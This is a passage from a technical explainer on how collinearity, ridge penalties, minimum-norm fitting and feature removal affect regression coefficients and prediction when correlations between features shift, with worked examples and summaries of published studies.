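Collinearity need not harm prediction if the correlations stay the same. When Σ′ = Σ, the trace in the formula for sampling noise equals the number of features p, so the expected excess error is about σ²p/n for any ρ. The individual coefficients can be very uncertain, but their errors cancel in the predictions.

In Sundberg's example, several toxic compounds tend to occur together in nature in certain proportions, so it is difficult to tell from natural samples how toxic each compound is by itself. A model can still predict the toxicity of a new sample well if the compounds appear in about the same proportions. Sundberg considers it crucial whether the collinearity is inherent in the type of data or only a result of the study's design. Collecting more data from the same population will usually not remove the collinearity.

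Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues tested this in *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* (2022), using models that estimate the risk that radiotherapy for head and neck cancer will cause a dry mouth or swallowing problems. The features include radiation doses to nearby organs, and these doses are strongly correlated. The researchers simulated patients from the means and covariances of 740 real ones and fitted models with 7 to 43 features to samples of 592 simulated patients. For each set of features, they compared a version with a median VIF of 5 or 7 to one with a median VIF of 43.

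They repeated each simulation 100 times and checked the models on 10,000 new cases from the same distribution. Collinearity had no visible effect on how well any of the eight methods ranked patients by risk, or on how well the predicted risks matched the actual ones. Unpenalized logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, did worst with 43 features, whether collinearity was high or low. The least-squares formula σ²p/n likewise depends on the number of features but not on their correlations.

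The coefficients were less reliable than the predictions. Plain logistic regression was the only method whose coefficients were further from the true ones when collinearity was high. Repeating the whole procedure on new samples also gave less consistent sets of features and signs under high collinearity for three methods:

- plain logistic regression,
- the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients and sets some to zero,
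- a version that does not allow negative coefficients for radiation doses.

Sundberg advises against using ordinary least squares for prediction from collinear data, although he thinks it can predict well. Simulations by Leeuwenberg and colleagues offer limited support for a similar warning about logistic regression, because the choice of method made little difference to predictive performance unless there were many features relative to the number of patients with complications.

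The unstable coefficients could still matter in practice, because doctors use these models to choose between treatment plans and some planning software adjusts the doses to minimise the predicted risk. Leeuwenberg and colleagues warn that a coefficient near or below zero could lead to more radiation for an organ that is actually vulnerable. Such planning could also break the correlations between doses that held among earlier patients, which would move new patients along the low-variance directions. The simulations do not cover this case because they keep the collinearity unchanged, which Leeuwenberg and colleagues list as a limitation.

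### Simulations with changing correlations

Ecologists often fit a model in one region or period and use it in another, where the climate features may correlate differently. Dormann and colleagues describe a place where plant growth depends only on rainfall, but rainfall and temperature are negatively correlated. A regression may give some of the weight to temperature. If the climate then warms without any change in rainfall, the model will wrongly predict a change in growth.

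To study how much such changes matter, they simulated datasets with 1,000 observations and 21 features. Twenty of the features formed four clusters of five, with correlations only inside each cluster. The target followed one of five functions, from a single linear term to quadratic terms with an interaction. Eight levels of collinearity and 100 repetitions gave 4,000 datasets. Dormann and colleagues compared 23 methods on new data of five types, in which the collinearity

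- stayed the same,
- became somewhat stronger,
- became somewhat weaker,
- weakened only at high values of the features,
- disappeared.

In the first three cases, the average error across all methods and functions did not rise with the collinearity of the training data, but in the last two it rose substantially and became much more variable. According to the abstract, every approach tested predicted worse when the collinearity structure changed. Most methods tolerated a condition number below 10, and Dormann and colleagues consider the usual warning level of 30 clearly too high for most of them.

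The benchmark was a reference model that already had the right features and functional form, and Dormann and colleagues note that collinearity is not a problem when the correct form is known. The ordinary regression model instead started with linear, quadratic and interaction terms for all 21 features and dropped terms step by step, so it could keep the wrong feature from a correlated cluster. Using x₂ in place of x₁, with a coefficient of 1, gives an excess error of 2(1 − ρ′), which is 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99 and 2 if the correlation disappears.

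The same reasoning may explain why Dormann and colleagues found that principal component regression did no better than ordinary regression under severe collinearity. This method typically drops the low-variance directions and fits the target to the others. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) proves that it can work well even if the low-variance directions vary much more when the model is used, but only if the true coefficients lie mainly along the high-variance directions. A target that depends on one feature of a cluster does not meet this condition. With two features, for example, the coefficients (1, 0) lie equally along (1, 1) and (1, −1).

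Dormann and colleagues conclude that a correlation above 0.7 is an appropriate sign that collinearity is starting to distort a model severely. Their simulations are weak evidence for that exact number, though, since selecting features with a threshold of 0.4 gave almost the same results. They explain that this was probably because the correlations within each cluster were very high. By the trace formula, two features with a correlation of 0.7 have a VIF of only 2.

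Chen, Liang and Feng, in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, a 2022 preprint, separated the effect of changed correlations from that of feature values outside the training range, which they call predictor novelty. They used three features and varied five things:

| What varied | Levels |
|---|---|
| Correlations in training | High (0.7 to 0.9), medium (0.4 to 0.6) or low (0.1 to 0.3) |
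| Correlation of the first two features in use | 19 values from −0.9 to 0.9 |
| Increase in one feature, as a multiple of its training range | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 2, 4 or 6 |
| True relation | Linear, with a quadratic term, or with a quadratic and a product term |
| Method | Linear regression or random forests, which average many decision trees |

This gave 2,394 combinations, each repeated 1,000 times with 1,000 observations. Chen and colleagues report that prediction errors doubled when the correlation changed by more than 0.9, or when one feature rose by 0.4 times its training range. Changed correlations caused the largest errors in complex models trained on highly collinear features. Novelty (the shift in feature values) had the larger effect overall, and at moderate levels it reduced the additional harm from a changed correlation. These figures come from the preprint; the journal version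 is *Influence of model complexity, training collinearity, collinearity shift, predictor novelty* (2023).

The trace formula helps to interpret the doubling. When the relation is linear and the training correlations are high, it gives linear regression an expected excess error of about 0.001 if nothing changes and about 0.005 if the correlation between the first two features goes from 0.9 to −0.9. Because the noise variance in the simulations is 0.25, even this complete reversal would raise the root mean squared error against the noisy target by only about 1%, given a correct model and 1,000 observations. Against the target without noise, the error would rise by a factor of about 1.8 if the correlation disappeared and 2.3 if it reversed. The reported threshold is therefore plausible for the linear case only if the errors exclude the noise.

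Chen and colleagues found linear regression more tolerant of both kinds of change than random forests. But they gave both methods the true features and the correct quadratic and product terms, and they recommend linear regression only when an analyst knows these.

### Models of real species

In *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2019) used real data on 22 carnivorous mammals in North America and nine marsupials in Australia. They fitted models with Maxent, a method that uses climate data to estimate where a species lives and penalises complex models. For each species, they randomly selected up to four climate features, either from all 19 or only from those with correlations below 0.7. They tested the models on randomly chosen locations or on a separate region.

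Across 4,928 models, a score for how well the model ranks locations fell by about 0.05 when the model was applied to a separate region, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were lower where the correlations between features had changed more and where the climate was less familiar. The strength of the correlations in training had no detectable effect, and avoiding highly correlated features did not help, even in a new region.

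This seems to contradict the simulations, in which high collinearity in training made later changes more harmful. Feng and colleagues attribute their result to Maxent's penalty, which limits the weight on redundant features. They also estimated the effects of collinearity in training and of the change in correlations separately, which could miss the harm from their combination, the main source of harm according to the eigenvalue calculation. Because the regions were real, a species might also have responded differently to the same climate in a new region, so the changed correlations may not explain all of the lower scores.

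The studies also differ on whether strong correlations are likely to change. Dormann and colleagues report that the correlation between daily temperature and rainfall in four American cities varied by 0.2 over decades and sometimes changed sign. The correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air was about 0.8 and varied by only 0.1. They argue that strong correlations vary less because they often have a stable physical cause. Feng and colleagues say that nobody can predict from the strength of a correlation how much it will change.

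Even if strong correlations change less than weak ones, a small change in a strong correlation can increase the error more. In the two-feature formula, a drop in correlation from 0.8 to 0.7 multiplies the expected excess error from sampling noise by about 1.2, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.89 multiplies it by about 6.

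## How ridge and minimum-norm fitting share weight between correlated features

When features are strongly correlated, the coefficients along low-variance directions are poorly determined, and the usual remedy is to penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression does this by minimising the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. The penalty makes the coefficients more stable, but it also puts weight on redundant spurious features that ordinary least squares would leave at zero.

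### What the penalty does in each direction

Setting the derivative of the penalised error to zero gives (Σ + λI)w = c, where I is the identity matrix. The ridge coefficients are therefore

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c.

For a sample, the estimate is (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Some works, including *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), use λ where this formula has nλ, so their λ is n times the λ here for the same estimate.

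Adding λI leaves the eigenvectors of Σ unchanged and adds λ to every eigenvalue. Along an eigenvector with variance ℓ, the ridge coefficient is

ℓ/(ℓ + λ)

times the least-squares coefficient. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) describes this factor as a soft threshold, because it is close to 1 when ℓ is much larger than λ and close to 0 when ℓ is much smaller.

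For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, the variances are 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). With λ = 0.1, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficients along these directions by 0.95 and 0.5, respectively. Sampling noise in the coefficients shrinks by the same factors, so its variance falls by about 10% along (1, 1) and by 75% along (1, −1).

### How a redundant feature gains weight

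The ridge penalty shrinks the true coefficients along with the noise. Let x be a core feature and s a spurious one, both standardised with correlation ρ, and let the target be y = x. Least squares gives the coefficients (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1), so the coefficient of s is zero only because the second entries cancel. At ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, ridge regression multiplies the first part by 0.95 and the second by 0.5, so they no longer cancel and the coefficients become (0.725, 0.225).

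In general, the coefficient of s is

λρ/((1 + λ)² − ρ²).

It is zero at λ = 0 and largest at λ = √(1 − ρ²), where the coefficient of x is ½. The table shows the result for ρ = 0.9 and the excess error if the correlation stays the same or disappears.

| Penalty λ | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of s | Excess error at ρ′ = 0.9 | Excess error at ρ′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
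| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The coefficient of s falls again under large penalties, but only because all the coefficients shrink. Its ratio to the coefficient of x keeps rising towards ρ, since w becomes proportional to the covariances c as λ grows.

Ridge coefficients can also change when the true linear relation stays the same. Refitting the model with λ = 0.1 after the correlation disappeared would give coefficients of 0.91 and 0 instead of 0.73 and 0.23, even though y = x throughout. *TRACE* (2026) derives a similar result for a change in the features' means, which changes the best ridge coefficients even with unlimited data and an unchanged true relation.

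### Whether the leak is worth its cost

With unlimited data, the penalty in this example only does harm. With a small sample, it can reduce the error after a shift despite the weight it puts on s. Suppose the training table has 20 observations whose covariances match Σ exactly, and the target is x plus noise of variance 1. The expected excess errors are then:

| Correlation in use | Least squares | Ridge with λ = 0.1 |
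|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| −0.9 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

When the correlation breaks, ridge regression has roughly half the error of least squares, even though its expected coefficient for s is 0.225 instead of zero. Least squares gets that coefficient right on average, but its estimate varies so much between samples that its predictions are worse.

To see which penalty is best, let b be the true coefficient along a direction with variance ℓ in training and ℓ′ in use. That direction contributes

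ℓ′(σ²ℓ/n + λ²b²)/(ℓ + λ)²

to the expected excess error. The first term in the brackets comes from noise and the second from shrinkage. The minimum is at λ = σ²/(nb²), which depends on neither ℓ nor ℓ′. For the true coefficients (1, 0), b² is ½ in both directions, so λ = 2σ²/n = 0.1 is the best penalty for all three correlations in the table.

This agreement depends on the true coefficients having equal components along the two directions. If most of the true signal lay along the low-variance direction, that direction would need a smaller penalty than the other. An analyst who tuned λ on data like the training set would then choose too large a penalty for data with a weaker correlation, because errors along the low-variance direction add little to the prediction error on training-like data.

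The penalty should also shrink as the sample grows. With 2,000 observations, the best λ in this example is 0.001. Keeping λ at 0.1 would give an excess error of about 0.13 if the correlation disappeared, compared with 0.005 for least squares.

### Perfect correlation

When two features are perfectly correlated, the training data do not determine how to divide the weight between them. Let x₁ = a·u and x₂ = b·u, where u has variance 1 and is also the target. Every pair of coefficients with aw₁ + bw₂ = 1 predicts perfectly. The minimum-norm solution is the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which points in the same direction as (a, b):

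w₁ = a/(a² + b²)
w₂ = b/(a² + b²).

The ridge coefficients have a² + b² + λ in their denominators, so they approach this solution as λ goes to zero. Gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps, also reaches it when it starts from zero. Each step adds multiples of training rows to the coefficients, and every row here is a multiple of (a, b), so the coefficients stay a multiple of (a, b) too.

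Now suppose the two features disagree in use, so that x₁ = a, which indicates u = 1, and x₂ = −b, which indicates u = −1. The prediction is

(a² − b²)/(a² + b²).

The prediction takes the sign of the feature with the larger scale, whether that feature is core or spurious. If a is twice b, the prediction is 0.6.

The number of features matters as well as their scale. Suppose a model has one core feature and m copies of a spurious one, all standardised and perfectly correlated in training. Each gets a weight of 1/(m + 1). If the spurious copies then take the opposite sign to the core feature, the prediction is (1 − m)/(1 + m), or −0.8 for nine copies.

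*Mathematics of Data Science* gives the example of medical studies that measure far more genes than they have patients. With more features than observations, many coefficient vectors usually fit the sample exactly, even if no two features are perfectly correlated. Minimum-norm fitting then selects one of them in the same way, according to the scale and number of the features.

### Scale and standardising

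Changing the units of a feature does not affect the predictions of ordinary least squares when Σ has an inverse, but it does affect those of ridge and minimum-norm fitting. Suppose floor area and number of rooms are perfectly correlated in training, with standard deviations of 40 square metres and 1.5 rooms. For a home with floor area one standard deviation above average and number of rooms one standard deviation below, the minimum-norm prediction is 0.997, on a scale where 1 follows floor area alone and −1 follows number of rooms alone. If the analyst records floor area in hundreds of square metres, its standard deviation becomes 0.4 and the prediction for the same home becomes −0.87, which mostly follows the number of rooms.

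Standardising both features removes this dependence on units and gives each a weight of ½, so the prediction for that home is zero. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (2026) notes that ridge regression gives highly correlated features similar coefficients instead of selecting one. That holds for features on similar scales. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients, would put all the weight on the feature with the larger scale. If the scales were equal, its penalty would not determine how to divide the weight.

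Ridge regression shrinks the coefficient of a two-valued feature more when one value is rare. If 1% of homes have a swimming pool, a feature coded as 0 or 1 has a variance of about 0.01. With λ = 0.1 and no correlation with other features, ridge regression shrinks its coefficient to 9% of the least-squares value, compared with 71% for a feature that is 1 in half the homes. Standardising raises both to 91%. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows that dividing such features by their standard deviation reduces this dependence on the share of ones in ridge regression, while the lasso requires dividing by the variance. In both cases, the division makes the coefficients noisier.

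Standardising treats core and spurious features alike, but an analyst who knows which feature to suspect can scale it down so that ridge penalises it more. Multiplying a standardised feature by k has the same effect as changing the penalty on its coefficient from λ to λ/k². In the earlier example with ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, multiplying s by 0.1 raises its penalty to 10. Its coefficient, measured on the original scale, falls from 0.225 to 0.008, while that of x rises from 0.73 to 0.90.

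### A competition between text features

In August 2026, researchers tested which of two perfectly correlated features a classifier follows, using the activations (internal numerical states) of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. For example, they trained a classifier on Spanish passages with computer code and English passages of ordinary prose. They tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it had learned the language or the code. With 37 text features and both ways of pairing their values, this gave 1,326 tests.

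In one method, the researchers trained a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, on activations averaged over each passage. They gave each feature a strength score and used the difference between two features' scores to predict which would win. These predictions were correct for 96.5% of the pairs left out when fitting the scores. A feature's strength for the probe closely tracked how far it moved the average activations. This relation was much weaker when the researchers trained the whole language model instead of a probe.

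The probe may behave like the minimum-norm solution. If two features move the activations by distances a and b in perpendicular directions, minimum-norm fitting gives a score proportional to a² − b² when they disagree. But the probes were logistic classifiers with a strong penalty, and the researchers note that the features' effects on activations do not add up perfectly.

The researchers also say the work is not fully rigorous. An AI system ran most of the experiments, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the generated passages were only spot-checked. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct.

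### Many core and spurious features

Bombari and Mondelli extend the ridge leakage analysis to data with d core and d spurious features, where the target again depends linearly on the core features alone. Let C be the covariance between the original target and the model's output after the core features are replaced with unrelated ones, as in their boat example. In the two-feature example with ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, C is the spurious feature's weight times its correlation with the core feature, or 0.225 × 0.9 ≈ 0.20.

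Without a penalty, the expected value of C is zero. Bombari and Mondelli show that when there are many more observations than features, C is also very likely to be close to zero in a single sample, within a bound that shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

Their Theorem 1 covers λ > 0. It assumes normally distributed features and a number of observations proportional to d, and it limits how large or small the eigenvalues of Σ can be. For large d, C is then close to

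wₛ(τ)ᵀcₛ,

where wₛ(τ) holds the spurious features' population ridge coefficients at penalty τ, and cₛ holds their covariances with the target. The effective penalty τ is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ).

The trace is the sum of the factors ℓ/(ℓ + τ) over all directions, so it is at most 2d. A limited sample therefore acts like a larger penalty. For example, with 800 features and 2,000 observations, τ can be up to 1.67 times λ.

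To interpret the result, Bombari and Mondelli prove three upper bounds on the size of this expression:

- The first is the largest singular value of the matrix of covariances between core and spurious features. If they are uncorrelated, C is zero.
- The second is the square of the largest eigenvalue of Σ, divided by τ. A very large penalty therefore drives C to zero, but only by shrinking all the predictions.
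- The third is proportional to τ and depends on the covariances among the spurious features. It increases with their largest eigenvalue and decreases with the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement.

The Schur complement is Σₛₛ − ΣₛₓΣₓₓ⁻¹Σₓₛ, where the subscripts mark the blocks of Σ for the core features x and the spurious features s. It is the covariance matrix of the part of the spurious features that the core features do not linearly explain. A small eigenvalue means the core features nearly determine some combination of the spurious ones. With one feature of each kind, the Schur complement is 1 − ρ² and the third bound is τρ²/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.43, about twice the actual value.

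Bombari and Mondelli use the largest eigenvalue to measure how simple the spurious features are. A blue background makes many pixels vary together, so most of its variance lies along a few directions. The m identical copies in the earlier example are an extreme case, since all their variance lies along one direction with eigenvalue m.

Experiments are needed to check whether C follows these trends, because the theory gives only upper bounds. On simulated Gaussian data with λ = 1, C rose with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious features and fell as the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement increased. Bombari and Mondelli also used 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from the CIFAR-10 image collection. They whitened the backgrounds to different degrees, which spreads the variance more evenly across directions. More whitening made the model rely less on the background but increased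 the error on ordinary test images.

### The best penalty for familiar data

The third dataset, Color-MNIST, contains handwritten zeros and ones in which colour correlates with the digit. On both this dataset and the Gaussian data, increasing the penalty λ within a range around 0.1 reduced the test error but raised C. C kept rising until λ was about 1 for the Gaussian data and about 10 for Color-MNIST.

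Bombari and Mondelli prove that, in their large-sample formulas, the penalty with the lowest test error is positive and lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing. Their proof requires the core features to be uncorrelated with unit variance. It also requires a minimum number of observations per feature, which depends on the noise and the eigenvalues of Σ. With noise of variance 1 and eigenvalues from 0.1 to 1.9, this minimum is about 4,200. For comparison, the MNIST digits dataset has about 30 images per input value.

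The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it appears very conservative. In the two-feature example, C peaks at a penalty of 0.44, while the best penalty is 2σ²/n. With a noise variance of 1, five observations are enough to bring the best penalty below 0.44.

Choosing λ by its error on familiar data will therefore usually produce a model that relies partly on spurious features. This reliance does not necessarily make predictions worse after a shift. Bombari and Mondelli show that when the core and spurious features become independent, the error against the noiseless target is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), assuming that the predictions and the noiseless target both have mean zero and variance 1. This bound rises with C, but it is only 0.04 at C = 0.2 and 0.27 at C = 0.5. The example with 20 observations shows that a penalty can raise C and still lower the expected error after the correlation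 disappears.

### Penalties that nobody set

A model can behave as if it had a ridge penalty even when λ is zero. Bombari and Mondelli show this for random-features models, which multiply the inputs by a fixed random matrix, apply a nonlinear function and then fit a linear regression to the results. When there are many more random features than observations, the predictions are close to those of ridge regression on the original inputs with the penalty

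2dν/n + 2dλ/(pμ²).

Here p is the number of random features, μ measures the linear part of the nonlinear function, and ν is the size of its nonlinear part relative to its linear part. The first term is positive even if λ = 0. The result also holds for inputs from a new distribution.

They tested it with d = 400 and n = 2,000. For the function tanh, which flattens large values, the effective penalty at λ = 0 is about 0.05, and C was clearly positive. For a nearly linear function, the effective penalty is about 0.005, and C was close to zero. A two-layer neural network trained on Color-MNIST and on the boats and trucks also relied on spurious features when the penalty was almost zero. This result agrees with the theorem, although the theorem does not cover networks with both layers trained.

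Adversarial training has a similar effect. It fits a model to inputs altered, within a limit ε, to make the error as large as possible. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that for linear regression this amounts to minimising the average of (|y − wᵀx| + ε‖w‖)². If ε limits the length of the alteration, ‖w‖ is the length of the coefficient vector, so the training penalises large coefficients much as ridge regression does.

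In simulations by Moayeri and colleagues with two core and three spurious features, a larger ε increased the share of squared weight on the spurious features when ε limited the combined change across features. When ε limits the change to each feature separately, the penalty applies to the sum of absolute coefficients, and the spurious features gained weight only if their scale was larger than that of the core features. In tests of twenty image classifiers, they also found that adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds than normally trained models did.

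### When a penalty removes spurious weight

A penalty can also make a model rely less on spurious features if they lie along low-variance directions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) give an example in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using linear probes that predict a number from a network's activations. They call a direction spurious if it covaries with that number in the sample but the network does not use it to produce its output. If the activations barely vary along such a direction, even a tiny covariance can give it a large least-squares weight, which the penalty limits.

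One experiment tested probes that predict people's birth years from 4,096 activations of the language model Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 names. To check whether the model used a probe's direction, the experiment replaced the activation along that direction with its value for another person and measured whether the model's answer moved to that person's decade. With the least-squares probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. The best ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction optimised for this test. However, the least-squares probe fitted the birth years better, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe.

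Emneby and colleagues found the same problem in a small network for which they could list every possible input sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise did not cause it there. Sampling noise was a possible cause in the other network, where even a large sample of activations gave fewer than two observations per feature. In both networks, increasing the penalty improved the results up to a point and then made them worse.

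Ridge regression favours high-variance directions over low-variance ones, whether or not they are spurious. The penalty increases reliance on spurious features in Bombari and Mondelli's data, because separating them from the core features requires low-variance directions. It reduced that reliance in the probes that Emneby and colleagues studied, where the directions the network did not use had low variance. However, they chose λ by testing the network's response, which is not possible in an ordinary regression on observed data.

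### Ridge regression on new feature distributions

The two-feature calculations assume that one penalty suits both directions, but this assumption can fail badly with many features. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* studies covariate shift for a linear relation when the training data has a few high-variance directions and many low-variance ones.

Ridge regression can perform nearly as well after the data distribution changes as before if the true coefficients lie mainly along the directions that had high variance in training. The variance along those directions must also not grow much, nor must the total size of the variances along the other directions. How the variance is divided among the low-variance directions does not matter, because a new observation is almost perpendicular to the noise that the model fitted there.

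The paper also gives a case in which ridge regression does poorly. In training, a few directions have variance 1 and about √n others have variance about 1/√n. At test time, every direction has variance 1. Suppose λ is well above 1/√n but below 1. Noise along each of the √n directions then adds about σ²/(n√n λ²) to the excess error, or σ²/(nλ²) in total. Shrinking the true coefficients adds about λ²‖β‖². The product of these two terms is σ²‖β‖²/n for any such λ, so their sum is at least 2σ‖β‖/√n. A smaller λ would increase the error from noise even further.

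Principal component regression avoids this trade-off by dropping the low-variance directions, provided it can identify them and they contain little of the true signal. In this example, its error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, these rates give 0.0001 and 0.01 respectively, ignoring constant factors.

When the data come from several groups with different feature distributions, an analyst could also fit a separate ridge model to each group and combine their predictions. Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, find that a single model fitted to all the data always does better if the true coefficients are random draws, the relation is linear and the analyst tunes every penalty optimally. If the coefficients are fixed, which approach does better depends on their values and on how the distributions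 differ.

Minimum-norm fitting can also shrink coefficients along high-variance directions. In *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, Li and Sonthalia (2026) analyse the case where one direction, the spike, has h times the variance of each of the others. Let κ be the number of features divided by the number of observations. When κ is large, the many ordinary directions act like a ridge penalty of about κ times their variance, so the fitted coefficient along the spike is only h/(h + κ) times the true one.

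If the ordinary directions have variance 1 and the true coefficient along the spike is 1, the missing part adds about hκ²/(h + κ)² to the error. When h = κ, this is κ/4, which grows without limit as the number of features per observation increases. Li and Sonthalia call this catastrophic overfitting. It occurs whenever h grows with κ but more slowly than κ², and a still stronger spike brings the error back down. "Catastrophic" refers to the absolute error, but the target's variance also grows with h, so at h = κ the model still explains about three quarters of the variation along the spike.

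Li and Sonthalia added explicit ridge penalties of several sizes in simulations with h = κ, and none removed the problem. The fraction h/(h + κ) predicts this, since an added penalty only shrinks the coefficient along the spike further.

The error is worse when the target's dependence on the spike differs between training and use. It then grows without limit as the spike's variance does, even if the spike is strong enough for the model to learn its training coefficient almost exactly. In that case, the excess error is the squared change in the coefficient times the variance along the spike.

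## Removing features, rebalancing data and reweighting samples

A ridge penalty changes how a model distributes weight across its features. An analyst who distrusts some features can also drop them, change the mix of the training data, or use unlabelled data from the population where the model will run. All of these remedies work with labelled data from a single source. Each reduces only part of the gap between the fitted coefficients and the best ones for that population. The gap can come from fitting error, a nonlinear relation between the features and the outcome, or a change in that relation.

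### Where the weight of a dropped feature goes

Dropping a feature s with coefficient γ reverses the update formula. The other coefficients change from a to a + γδ, where δ is the vector of coefficients from regressing s on all the remaining features. Some of those features may also be spurious, and most of the weight on s can shift to them.

Take the earlier case in which the target is true floor area, with variance 1, and the recorded floor area contains noise of variance 1. Suppose the analyst also has a gas bill and an electricity bill, each equal to true floor area plus noise of variance 0.25. With all three features in the model, the recorded area gets a coefficient of 1/10 and each bill gets 2/5. Regressing the electricity bill on the other two features gives 1/6 for the recorded area and 2/3 for the gas bill. Dropping the electricity bill therefore

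- raises the coefficient of the recorded area by 2/5 × 1/6 = 1/15, to 1/6,
- raises the coefficient of the gas bill by 2/5 × 2/3 = 4/15, to 2/3.

Now suppose the homes switch to heat pumps, and the gas bill becomes unrelated to floor area but keeps its variance.

| Features besides recorded floor area | Mean squared error in training | Error after the gas bill's link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Both bills | 0.10 | 0.50 |
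| Gas bill | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Electricity bill | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dropping the gas bill removes the error caused by the changed relation. Dropping the electricity bill instead makes the model worse than always predicting the average, which has an error of 1. So removing a feature protects against a changed relation only if the analyst knows which relation will change.

### When dropping a redundant feature raises the error

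Dropping a feature also affects the fitting error. Khani and Liang isolate this effect by assuming no noise and a spurious feature that is an exact linear combination of the core features. With enough data, dropping the spurious feature would change nothing, but they study minimum-norm fitting with fewer observations than features.

In the simplest example, the target is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the spurious feature is s = x₁ + αx₂. The only training case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the minimum-norm solution has coefficients of 2 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. With s, the minimum-norm solution has coefficients of 1 on both x₁ and s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since s = x₁ + αx₂, the second model predicts 2x₁ + αx₂.

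Both models use the correct coefficient for x₁. For x₂, whose true coefficient is 2, the model without s uses 0 and the model with s uses α, so removing s raises the error whenever |α − 2| < 2. For example, removing s quadruples the squared error at α = 3 but reduces it by more than half at α = 5.

The general case works the same way. Let y = θᵀx and s = δᵀx, and let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the directions the training rows span. Without s, the fitted coefficients are Pθ. With a weight w on s, the core features need the coefficients P(θ − wδ) to fit the data. Minimising the sum of squares ‖P(θ − wδ)‖² + w² gives

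w = δᵀPθ/(1 + δᵀPδ).

The predictions are then the same as those of a model with the coefficients Pθ + w(I − P)δ on x. So s adds a guess about the directions that the training data never covered. Writing u = (I − P)θ and v = (I − P)δ for the uncovered parts, the excess error is uᵀΣ′u without s and (u − wv)ᵀΣ′(u − wv) with it. Removal raises the error exactly when

2w vᵀΣ′u > w² vᵀΣ′v.

This is Khani and Liang's Proposition 1. The target and the spurious feature must be related in the same way in the uncovered directions as in the covered ones, after allowing for how much the features vary in use. The weight w must also be small enough not to overshoot.

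Σ′ can be the covariance matrix of any group, so removing a feature can help one group and harm another. Suppose y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃, and the only training case has x₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The model with s effectively gives x₂ a coefficient of 2, which is correct, and x₃ a coefficient of −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets without s. Removing s lowers the error if Σ′₂₂ + 2Σ′₂₃ < 3Σ′₃₃. (The paper prints the 3 on the wrong term.) If x₂ and x₃ are uncorrelated, removing s harms groups in which the variance of x₂ is more than three times that of x₃.

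### Why disjoint features and balanced data are not enough

Dropping a spurious feature may be unsafe even when it depends on different core features than the target does, because dropping it can change the core features' coefficients. Let the target be y = x₁ + x₃ and the spurious feature be s = x₂ + x₄, with one training case in which x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = 0. Without s, the minimum-norm solution gives x₁ and x₂ a coefficient of ½ each. With s, it gives x₁, x₂ and s a coefficient of ⅓ each.

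In new cases where x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = 1, the model without s misses the contribution of x₃ entirely, so its squared error is 1. The model with s has a squared error of 4/9 if x₄ = 1 and 16/9 if x₄ = −1, so removing s raises the error in the first case and lowers it in the second. Khani and Liang prove that removal can have either effect for any θ and δ that are not proportional, given d ≥ 4 core features and fewer than d − 1 training cases. If θ and δ are proportional, removal never lowers the error.

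Even when the data are balanced, so that the target is independent of the spurious feature, removing that feature can either lower or raise the error. In Khani and Liang's example, the target is y = x₁ + x₃ and the spurious feature is s = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄. The training cases (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both have s = 1, and their targets are 1 and 0. The test cases (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1) have the same values of s and y. The model without s predicts 0 for both test cases, with a mean squared error of 0.5, while the model with s predicts −⅓ for both, with an error of 0.94. But for a case at (0, 0, 1, −2), which also has s = 1 and y = 1, the model with s is more accurate, predicting ⅓ instead of 0.

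Removing s always reduces the worst-case error when something can change s without changing the core features. This holds for changes within a limit that Khani and Liang derive from the size of x.

### Effects on groups of people

Khani and Liang also tested feature removal in classifiers, where their linear theory does not apply exactly. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset to predict whether a person is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

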